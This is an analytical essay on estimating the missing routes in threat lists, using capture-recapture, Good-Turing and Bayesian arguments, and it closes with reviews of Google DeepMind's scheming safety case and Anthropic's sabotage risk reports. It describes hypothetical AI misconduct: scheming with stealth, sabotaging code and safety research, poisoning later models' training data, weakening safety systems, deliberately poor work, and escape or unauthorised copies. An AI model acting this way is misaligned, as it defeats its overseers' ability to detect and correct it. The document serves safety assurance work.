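Suppose the company asks two teams to search a test copy of its payment system. Team A finds 12 routes to a wrongful payment, Team B finds 10, and 8 routes are on both lists. Team A therefore found 80 per cent of Team B's routes. If Team B's routes are a fair sample of all the routes there are, Team A found about 80 per cent of those too, so the total is about 15 (12 ÷ 0.8). Together the teams found 14 different routes (12 + 10 − 8), which leaves about one to find.

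The general formula for the total is n1·n2/m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers each team found and m is the number they have in common. Biologists developed the method, known as capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992. In these inspections, several people read the same document to look for faults.

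The formula assumes that the system stays the same between the two searches and that somebody can tell when two reports describe the same route. The estimate is sensitive to the second assumption. If a stricter referee decides that only 6 of the 8 shared routes are the same, the estimate rises from 15 to 20. The teams would then have found 16 different routes, leaving an estimated 4 unfound.

The teams must also search independently. If they swap notes, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Giving the teams different information, such as by having one examine the software and the other examine the clerks' habits, is a good way to find more routes, but it makes their lists overlap less and the estimate too high.

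The most troublesome assumption is that all routes are about equally easy to find. Suppose the system really has 30 routes. Each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 12 obvious ones and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 18 obscure ones. The teams work independently, and on average they get these results:

| | Obvious routes (12) | Obscure routes (18) | All routes (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
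| Team A finds | 10.8 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| Team B finds | 10.8 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| Both teams find | 9.7 | less than 0.1 | 9.8 |
| At least one team finds | 11.9 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Neither team finds | 0.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

With these averages, the formula gives 11.7 × 11.7 / 9.8, or about 14 routes in total. About 16 routes remain unseen, but the list looks finished because the teams have already found nearly 14. The overlap consists almost entirely of obvious routes, so it measures how good the teams are at finding those.

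Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method also underestimates the number of faults remaining in software, because software development does not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

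More teams help because they provide information about rare finds. A formula from ecology estimates the total number of routes by adding (t − 1)/t × f1²/(2·f2) to the number already found, where t is the number of teams, f1 is the number of routes that exactly one team found, and f2 is the number that exactly two teams found. For five teams in the example above, the average counts give an estimate of about 27, close to the true 30. But about six times out of ten, there would be no route that exactly two teams found, and the formula would divide by zero. Variants avoid this, but the result would still depend on a count of zero or one.

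These estimates help little with a necessity claim, which concerns only the routes that avoid the shared component. If either team finds such a route, the claim is false and an estimate is unnecessary. If neither does, n1, n2 and m are all zero for this group, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The estimate that one route remains also doesn't show whether that route needs the agent's login.

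### The chance that the next finding is new

Another method estimates how likely the next finding is to use a route not yet seen. Suppose the company runs an AI searcher against the test copy until it has caused 200 wrongful payments, then sorts these by route. Most routes appear many times, but three appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of routes that appeared once divided by the total number of findings, here 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing.

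To see why it works, imagine that any one of the 200 payments had come last. Its route would have been new only if no other payment had used it, which is true of 3 of the 200. If the next payment comes from the same process, the chance that its route is new should also be about 3 in 200.

If each wrongful payment found has a 1.5 per cent chance of using a new route, the chance that at least one of the next 50 does is about 53 per cent. The estimate doesn't show how serious the missing routes are, or how many there are, because one route with a 1.5 per cent chance gives the same figure as 1,000 routes whose chances add up to 1.5 per cent.

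Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the estimate for deciding when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound because it slightly exceeds the true value on average, but individual estimates can easily be too low. In their own simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true value in 47 per cent of runs.

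In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any makes it fail. He ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading images. The library never crashed, so he counted the different paths that inputs took through the code, treating each path as an ecologist would treat a species. If a new input crashed the library, that would count as a discovery, so the chance of a discovery is an upper limit on the chance of a crash.

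After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 paths that had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. The estimate of the total number of paths was less stable, falling from about 6,400 at 12 hours to 5,408 by the end of the week.

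Someone testing an AI agent can also count something more common than the harm itself. If 3,000 runs produce no wrongful payment, the tester can sort the runs by what the agent did, such as which tools it used and in what order, and count the sequences that appeared only once. A high share of these would suggest that the agent is still producing new behaviour, some of which could include a route to the harm.

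Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for the fuzzer's search space, meaning the inputs it can generate by altering its starting files in the ways available to it. Likewise, the 1.5 per cent applies only to this searcher, with these instructions and permissions.

### Searchers who learn and attackers who switch

The estimate also requires the sampling to stay the same over time, and even a fuzzer can break this condition by using earlier results to choose later inputs. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5 per cent of the library's statements. A related formula forecast 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 per cent. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later presented estimators for such searches, where the probability of finding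 a particular error rises over time.

Departures from the assumptions can also make the estimate too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses one such case, in which parts of a program run together, so one unusual input can reach many new parts at once. Treating these parts as independent discoveries overstates the remaining risk and can lead people to test for longer than they need to.

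An adversary can change the sampling much more. Suppose all 200 wrongful payments came from runs in which the finance login worked. Because of this sample, the company withdraws the login, so an agent seeking money can no longer use any of the sampled routes. If it succeeds again, the chance that it does so by a new route is 100 per cent, not 1.5 per cent. The sample can therefore no longer be used to estimate that chance.

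Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. When users do it, defects count according to how many people they affect, so ten defects behind an obscure menu matter less than one on the sign-in screen. This is sensible for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for the obscure menu if the sign-in screen is secure. The researchers also limit their estimate to the current software, so it doesn't carry over to a version with a new safeguard.

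The rules of a search can also distort the counts. If a bounty bars people from reusing a route that has already been reported, every route appears exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be a new route is always 100 per cent. The rule is still a good one, but an organiser who wants a usable estimate needs a separate phase in which searchers report every route they find, including repeats.

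### How often separate searchers find the same flaw

Computer security researchers have measured how much independent searches overlap. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined how often more than one party reported the same software flaw. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system. Earlier estimates were between 1 and 9 per cent.

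Ablon and Bogart at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Ablon's presentation of the work, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that other people independently discover and disclose in a given period. CyberScoop reports a rate of 5.7 per cent a year. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, and The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer. At 5.7 per cent a year, a flaw has about a two-in-three chance of going 6.9 years without anyone else disclosing it.

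The two rates measure different things. RAND's figure covers flaws that their finders kept secret, and it counts a rediscovery only if somebody disclosed it. The true overlap could be higher, because the data would miss any rediscovery that another government or criminal group also kept secret. Herr and colleagues instead studied reported flaws. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. This may be partly because people with the same new tool or idea find the same flaws at about the same time, and partly because repairs stop later searchers from finding them.

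If searchers usually miss flaws that others have found, many flaws probably remain unfound. A reviewer should therefore be a little suspicious when two red teams report nearly identical lists of routes through a complicated system. The lists could be nearly complete, but in the 30-route example they matched because both teams had found the obvious routes.

Both studies date from 2017, before AI systems could find serious flaws on their own. If thousands of people now run the same few models over the same code, rediscovery rates are probably much higher. But the extra overlap would arise partly because the searchers have similar abilities, so it would not necessarily mean fewer flaws remain.

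### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the worst failures after release from such a test. They estimated the probability that the model would fail on each prompt, rather than only recording whether it did. These estimates can be informative even when every answer in the test was safe.

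The researchers extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities of failure. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), because the highest scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and if the line continues, it will halve again with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 would have one of 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but a deployment a hundred times larger would contain a prompt that causes a failure one time in ten.

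Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings for this test, the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time. They assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution, and did not study adversaries who adapt to the model.

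Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to measure the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. They also found that accurate estimates on one set of queries could predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

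The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So a red team that tries a route once, fails and crosses it off the list may have removed one that works occasionally, or that works with slightly different wording.

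Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the extrapolation can fail. They took real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors may occur because the test lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred, which a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't predict.

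This is the problem of the missing route in a setting where researchers can measure it. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that its worst scores follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The training presumably works only for kinds of input that resemble those in the training set. It could make the risk from known kinds of attack more predictable, but a developer would still need another way to learn which kinds exist.

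### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds no new route, Bayes' rule shows how much more confident one should be that the list is complete. The calculation requires the search power and a prior, which is the probability assigned to completeness before the search.

Imagine 100 lists, of which 30 are complete and 70 lack a route. A search of power 0.5 finds a missing route in 35 of the 70 incomplete lists and nothing in the other 35. It also finds nothing in the 30 complete lists. That makes 65 empty searches, of which 30 concern complete lists, so the probability of completeness rises from 0.3 to 30/65, or 0.46. With power 0.9, the search misses the route in only 7 incomplete lists, and the probability rises to 30/37, or 0.81. For a prior p and power w, the formula is:

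probability that the list is complete after an empty search = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − w))

| Prior | Power 0.1 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.9 | Power 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The colleague who looked over the finance team's list for ten minutes might have had a power of 0.1. If the prior was 0.3, finding nothing should have raised the team's confidence only to 0.32. A search that finds nothing needs a power of nearly 0.98 to raise confidence from 0.3 to 0.95.

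Several weaker searches can add up to a strong one if their failures are independent. Three searches of power 0.5 would all miss a route with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so their combined power is 0.875, and three empty results raise the probability that the list is complete from 0.3 to 0.77. But if all three miss exactly the same routes, the probability stays at 0.46, its value after the first empty search, however many more such searches are run. This could happen if any competent searcher would find half the possible missing routes and none would find the rest, for example because every team works from a diagram that omits the supplier directory.

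Most cases lie in between, but the same reasoning limits how confident the company can become. Suppose the probability that the list is complete starts at 0.3, and 20 per cent of the possible missing routes are out of reach for everyone the company might hire. Then no number of searches that find nothing can raise that probability above 0.68. To go higher, the company needs a searcher with different information or skills.

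A search that finds a new route shows that the list was incomplete. Adding the route fixes that gap, but it doesn't justify giving the longer list the same prior probability of being complete that the original list had. The discovery is also evidence about how the team makes lists, and a team that has missed one route is more likely to have missed another.

### Measuring search power by hiding known routes

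An organiser can estimate search power by hiding routes that somebody already knows and counting how many the searchers find. For the payment system, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Someone outside the search collects ten routes that work in the test copy. Some can be known routes that the organiser leaves off the list the searchers receive, and others can be old weaknesses that the company repaired and now reopens in the copy.
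2. The searchers work as they normally would, without knowing how many hidden routes there are or what they look like.
3. The organiser counts the hidden routes they found and notes which kinds they missed.

If the searchers find 7 of the 10, their estimated power is 0.7, and an empty search for anything further would raise the probability that the list is complete from a prior of 0.3 to 0.59. But ten routes is a small sample, and by a standard calculation, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true power anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93, which would put that probability between 0.40 and 0.86. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their power is at least 0.9, the searchers would have to find all of 29 hidden routes.

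The choice of hidden routes probably matters more than their number. Somebody already knows the hidden routes, so they are likely to be easier to find than those everybody has missed. In the 30-route example, an organiser who hid only obvious routes would measure a power of 0.9 for either team. An empty search would then seem to raise a prior of 0.3 to 0.81. If the missing route were obscure, the true power would be 0.05, and the search should raise the prior only to 0.31.

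Routes that caused real losses elsewhere, or that earlier searches missed for a long time, are good ones to hide. The organiser could also report the results separately for each kind of route. If a team finds nine out of ten technical weaknesses but only one in five routes that depend on a clerk's habits, a single average would not show how often it misses the second kind. If several teams search for the same hidden routes, the organiser can see whether they miss the same ones.

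Software testers use a similar method when they plant small faults, called mutants, in a program and count how many their tests catch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests treating each mutant as a species and estimating how many the testing could ever catch. This distinguishes faults that a longer search would find from those it would never find. If a company plants 50 faults and the estimate levels off at 40, the company needs a different kind of search to find the other ten.

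Hidden routes would also have made the classifier bounties easier to interpret, because the number of attempts alone doesn't show how likely a bounty was to find a universal jailbreak.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science study a closely related problem with eliminative inference, which rules out every rival explanation and accepts the one that is left. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could ever claim that no other hypothesis was imaginable. A necessity claim relies on the same kind of inference, since it rules out each listed route that might avoid the component and concludes that there is no other.

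The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of the time about as well as the accepted one. Later scientists thought of those theories and adopted them. Physicists in 1800, for example, could not have listed general relativity as a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. The argument doesn't depend on scientists having been careless or their evidence having been weak, so a careful team with a well-tested list shouldn't assume it is exempt.

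Chakravartty (2016) replies that the objection has less force against someone who believes only selected parts of a theory. A similar reply works for safety claims. After the bank-details fraud, the finance team could still say truthfully that the agent had not logged in to the finance system. The team had good evidence for that narrow claim, and finding a new route did not affect it. The discovery refuted the broader claim about every possible route to a wrongful payment.

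*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines when a failure to find alternatives should make people more confident in a theory. It treats the number of alternatives as unknown and gives each possible number a probability. Failing to find an alternative is more likely when there are few, so the failure makes small numbers more probable and supports the theory. The calculation for an empty search uses the same reasoning. This reasoning alone doesn't show how strong that support is.

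Their original proof assumes that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is. This would be doubtful for threat lists, because a complicated system probably has more routes and is also harder to search. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption.

Suppose a company can't tell whether its system is simple or tangled and thinks each equally likely. If the system is simple, the list has a 0.5 probability of being complete and a search has a power of 0.9. If it is tangled, both figures are 0.1. The overall prior is again 0.3. An empty search raises the probability of completeness to 0.91 if the system is simple, but only to 0.11 if it is tangled. It also raises the probability that the system is tangled from 0.5 to 0.62, because searches of tangled systems are more likely to find nothing. The overall probability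 of completeness rises to 0.41, less than the 0.46 the company would get by using the average power of 0.5.

Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, claims that the argument makes a significant difference only if people choose their priors for the number of alternatives in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field. If he is right, a threat analyst needs something like a successful field, with a record of lists that turned out to be complete. An organisation could start such a record by counting how many of its past lists later needed another route. If 14 of the last 20 did, the prior that a new list is complete should be no higher than about 0.3, and perhaps lower, since some of the other six may have gaps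 nobody has found yet.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts that a theory can gain support without new observations. This is less of a problem for threat lists, because an organiser can hide known routes and observe how well the searchers do. Physicists can hardly hide a known theory from their colleagues to find out how good they are at thinking of alternatives.

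Even so, the catch-all is hard to fit into the calculation, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each possibility. An analyst can estimate how often a search would miss a named route, such as a false invoice, but "any other route" doesn't describe a particular process on which to base an estimate. The calculation instead uses the power measured on hidden routes. This assumes that the unknown routes are about as hard to find as the hidden ones, which no search result can confirm while the routes remain unknown.

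The prior for the catch-all also has no obvious source when there is no record of earlier lists. An expert's estimate is a poor substitute, because the fault-tree experiments showed that people allow far too little for branches they can't see. Setting the prior to zero is worse, because under Bayes' rule no search result could ever raise it. A developer reporting an empty search can at least give the resulting probability for several priors and several values of search power, as in the table above, so that readers who disagree with an assumption can find the figure that follows from their own.

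## Reviewing a published claim that the list is complete

Outsiders usually see only the finished list of routes and the argument that it is complete, and may not know how long the search lasted. Two groups have examined such lists by AI developers in some detail. Six researchers reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind, mostly from published documents, and found no argument that its list was complete. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed a report by Anthropic with access to confidential material and accepted its list.

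### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The case is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It has this form:

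1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

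Line 1 claims that every route requires both stealth and situational awareness. For stealth, Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it appeals to expert consensus. Line 2 rests on Gemini's results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

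In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported the six researchers' assessment of this argument. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope, built a model of the system, drew up their own list of routes, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion.

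Google DeepMind considered three ways a misaligned model could do harm: by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers call these a useful starting point, but they found no argument that the three were enough and no sign that the company had used a recognised method of hazard analysis to find them. Google DeepMind may have unpublished supporting documents, so the finding applies only to the published case.

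The reviewers also read the works that Google DeepMind cites to show that situational awareness is needed. One of them, by Ngo and colleagues, explains why awareness matters for deception, but it also discusses failures that don't require awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. A reviewer can make this check in an afternoon, and it is a good way to find routes described in the developer's own sources.

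### Sorting the routes by what they need

Line 1 divides routes to severe harm by whether they need stealth, awareness, both or neither, and the claim is that every route needs both. Every route fits exactly one of these four cases, so a reviewer can check the claim by looking for routes that belong in the other three rows. The last column of this table shows where the reviewers' main candidates belong.

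| What the route needs | Closed if the model lacks at least one capability? | Closed if the model lacks both? | Candidates from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | The scheming that Google DeepMind had in mind |
| Stealth only | Not necessarily | Yes | A misaligned model receives the relevant information in its instructions |
| Awareness only | Not necessarily | Yes | A misaligned model weakens safety systems; a misaligned model persuades staff to reduce oversight |
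| Neither | No | No | Staff come to rely on AI too much; an employee's mistake gives a model too much freedom |

The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind argue that Gemini lacks both capabilities, rather than at least one, and the table shows why. If Gemini lacks both, the argument rules out the routes in three rows and no longer depends on the claim that every route needs both. No result from these tests would rule out the routes in the bottom row.

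The reviewers consider over-reliance highly plausible where oversight is weak. As staff hand more work to AI systems, they understand less of it, and the company may lose the ability to notice that something has gone wrong, even if the model has no aims of its own. The reviewers rate their examples of employee error, such as a badly isolated test environment, as moderately plausible without further defences. The agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three months later were of this general kind.

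The reviewers' list also has limits. They read Google DeepMind's three threat models before they began, although they advise others to make their own assessment first. They worked out only four classes of route in detail and left several other concerns for later, including whether many copies of a model, each with few permissions, could together do what none could do alone. Their list shows that Google DeepMind's was incomplete under some readings of the claim, but because they did not test their search power, it does not show how much is missing from both lists.

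### Accidents as counter-examples

The external reviewers cite two accidents as counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

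Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold, so the accident was not severe by the reviewers' definition, though it does show how fast a mistake can get past ordinary controls.

CrowdStrike is a stronger example. The reviewers put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more. The figure in the headline of the article they cite, "up to £2.3bn", is a maximum, but worldwide losses were presumably well above the threshold.

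Nobody at either company was trying to do harm. The CrowdStrike update does refute the safety case's claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But Google DeepMind's argument needs a premise about people who intend harm, and an accident is less direct evidence for that. A saboteur has to know which change will do damage and deliberately get it through review, whereas the CrowdStrike update was one of a great many changes and happened to get through. The accident shows that a single accepted change can cause severe harm, but not how often a deliberate attempt would succeed or how many times a saboteur could fail before somebody noticed.

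A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly in an appendix, may be the most informative. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up. The loss clears the threshold, and he took the positions deliberately, but he also concealed them and knew the bank's controls from an earlier job there. The case therefore gives some support to the view that deliberate harm on this scale takes both stealth and knowledge of one's situation. It counts against the claim that the stealth must match that of the best humans, unless Kerviel was among them.

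### Missing routes and changes of scope

An objection can be correct without showing that a route is missing. This table sorts the main objections from the external review by what would follow if each were correct.

| Objection | Consequence if it is right |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance or an employee's mistake could lead to severe harm | A route is missing if the claim covers all severe harm, but not if it covers only scheming |
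| A misaligned model could weaken the safety systems meant to contain its successors | A route is missing even for misaligned models, if the claim covers harm that comes later |
| Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe accidents | The required level of stealth has less support, but the list is unchanged |
| The deployment could supply some of the awareness and stealth | The claim must cover the whole system, not just the model |
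| Nine of the eleven awareness tests measure much the same thing | The evidence that the model lacks awareness is weaker, but the list is unchanged |
| Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or "internal deployment" | Nobody can judge the list until somebody fixes the scope |

The first objection depends on what Google DeepMind meant to claim. In its diagram, the company claims that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming, but the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming. The reviewers recommend that the company either narrow the claim or add arguments about the other routes to severe harm.

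Google DeepMind explained the intended claim to the reviewers before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understand that the broad wording was deliberate. The company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. If so, over-reliance and employee error are in scope, and the case depends heavily on oversight that Google DeepMind does not describe in any detail.

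The narrow wording excludes those routes, but it also makes the necessity claim less informative. Scheming is covert by definition, so harm through scheming always needs some stealth. The claim leaves open how much stealth is needed, and no list of routes can settle that without evidence about how good the oversight is.

The objection about successors depends on the period the claim covers. Google DeepMind expects its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, while the reviewers think harm by this route could take months or years to appear. The route belongs on the list if the claim is about what Gemini does during the four months, but probably doesn't if it is about harm that occurs in that time. The same question came up with the bank-details fraud.

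The reviewers think this route would probably need situational awareness. They think it generally wouldn't need stealth, because AI systems produce more code than people could reliably check. They rate its plausibility as low to moderate and rising. It is probably their best candidate for a missing route, because it involves a misaligned model and so counts even if the claim isn't widened to include accidents.

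The objection about the deployment resembles the question of whose login the finance team had blocked. Google DeepMind tested the model, but employees would use it with tools, stored memory, instructions and access rights. Even a model that could not work out where it was running might get that information from its instructions.

The objection about the tests concerns line 2 of the argument. Google DeepMind says awareness includes knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking out new ones, but nine of the eleven tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A set of tests can miss forms of a capability just as a list can miss routes, but fixing the tests would not add any routes to the list.

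### The standard of no credible doubt

The reviewers judged the case by Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each step in the argument needs a stated justification. When a step divides a claim into parts, the justification must include a reason to think the parts cover the whole, so any claim of completeness has to be written down.

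How hard this standard is for a list of routes to meet depends on which doubts count as credible. Somebody can always say that there may be a route nobody has thought of, and if that doubt counts, no open-ended list can meet the standard. If only specific doubts count, a developer can meet it by answering every objection raised so far, but there may be few objections only because few people looked for missing routes.

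The method offers a partial solution by allowing doubts to remain if somebody has assessed the risk they carry, told the decision-makers, and had the risk accepted. For the general doubt about missing routes, somebody would have to estimate, at least roughly, the share of routes left unlisted and name the person who accepts the risk. Google DeepMind described its own unresolved doubts as important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the company neither estimated the risk from those doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

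To find defeaters, two of the reviewers each went through one branch of the argument claim by claim, then criticised each other's work. They labelled each defeater with the claim it challenged and, where they could, recommended a way to resolve it. Google DeepMind had already raised 10 of the 20 defeaters on the published list, which is a credit to its openness. A reviewer who only repeats a developer's stated limitations may therefore miss about half of the defeaters.

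Several of the defeaters would apply to almost any necessity claim. Without the details about Gemini, they make a short checklist for a shared component:

- Could something around the system supply the component? In the payment example, the clerk's login did the work of the agent's.
- Could a different ability take its place? The agent might write the clerk a convincing message instead of editing the directory.
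- Could speed or repetition reduce how much of it is needed? Many small overpayments may attract less attention than one large one.
- Could the controls be weaker in practice than the claim assumes? A clerk with 300 invoices to pay by five o'clock may not check any of them properly.
- Could somebody help openly? A manager who wants a supplier paid early might approve the payment without being deceived.

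A "yes" to any of these doesn't prove that there is a missing route, but it gives the developer a specific possibility to answer.

### Anthropic's representative routes

Anthropic (2025) instead claims that the nine routes covered in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 are "sufficiently representative", so that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. The report assesses sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It excludes cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central part.

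Anthropic writes that it does not believe anyone understands the space of sabotage risks deeply, and it declines to argue that its list is sufficient. It aims instead to show that the evidence in the report would largely deal with any severe sabotage route. Anthropic calls this a narrower claim, but it covers every severe route, including ones nobody has described. It is easier to defend because it relies on general facts about the model, which a reviewer can check without a complete list.

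The pilot contains three such facts about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The first two make routes that need difficult actions less likely. The third does the same for routes that need many harmful actions over a long time, because those require consistent goals.

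The three facts give the least protection against a route that needs only a few simple actions. Anthropic rated each route by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest actions would be, so readers can see where such a route would fall. This table omits sabotage of research at other AI developers because Anthropic rated it "varied".

| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
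|---|---|---|---|
| **Low frequency** | Leaks of the developer's confidential information | | Targeted sabotage of safety research; hidden weaknesses in code; escape to outside computers |
| **Moderate frequency** | | Corrupted training data for later models | A lasting unauthorised copy inside the company |
| **High frequency** | Deliberately poor work on safety research | Influence over government decisions | |

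Leaks are the only entry in the top left cell. Anthropic says they are the route it was least able to rule out, and it also considered them the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight routes and no longer includes leaks. It keeps the same standard of representativeness and the same overall rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic may have dropped leaks because the harm was too indirect, which would be a reasonable change of scope. But the list now has no route in the cell for simple, rare actions, where the general facts help least, so a strong case against all eight routes gives little information about such actions. If the list is meant to be representative, it should probably include at least one.

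The general facts also gave weaker support by February. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company described its case for ruling out a dangerous level of autonomy as more tenuous than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also lowered its rating of some safeguards. For example, it downgraded its limited dependence on AI for safety research from a moderate protection against deliberately poor work to a weak one. However, its monitoring had improved, with a newer model checking what agents did.

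Anthropic can add a specific safeguard against a route it knows about, but only the general protections hold back a route it has not thought of. As models become more capable, those protections may weaken for every unlisted route at once. In its February discussion of safeguards, Anthropic claims only that the same measures would probably make unlisted routes less likely too.

The February report also shows why a reviewer should compare the list with the scope. Anthropic's description of the threat includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the eight named routes mostly concern deliberate acts, such as sabotage, escape or intentionally poor work. Over-reliance on AI, which appears in the external review of Google DeepMind's case, seems to fit Anthropic's stated scope but does not clearly match any of the eight routes. A reviewer who has no time to make a list can therefore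 use one that other people have made for a similar system.

### What METR accepted and what it questioned

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the pilot report claim by claim. One claim is that low risk on each of the nine routes indicates low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with this claim and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it "Sufficient", meaning it had found no problems or only minor ones. It also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low.

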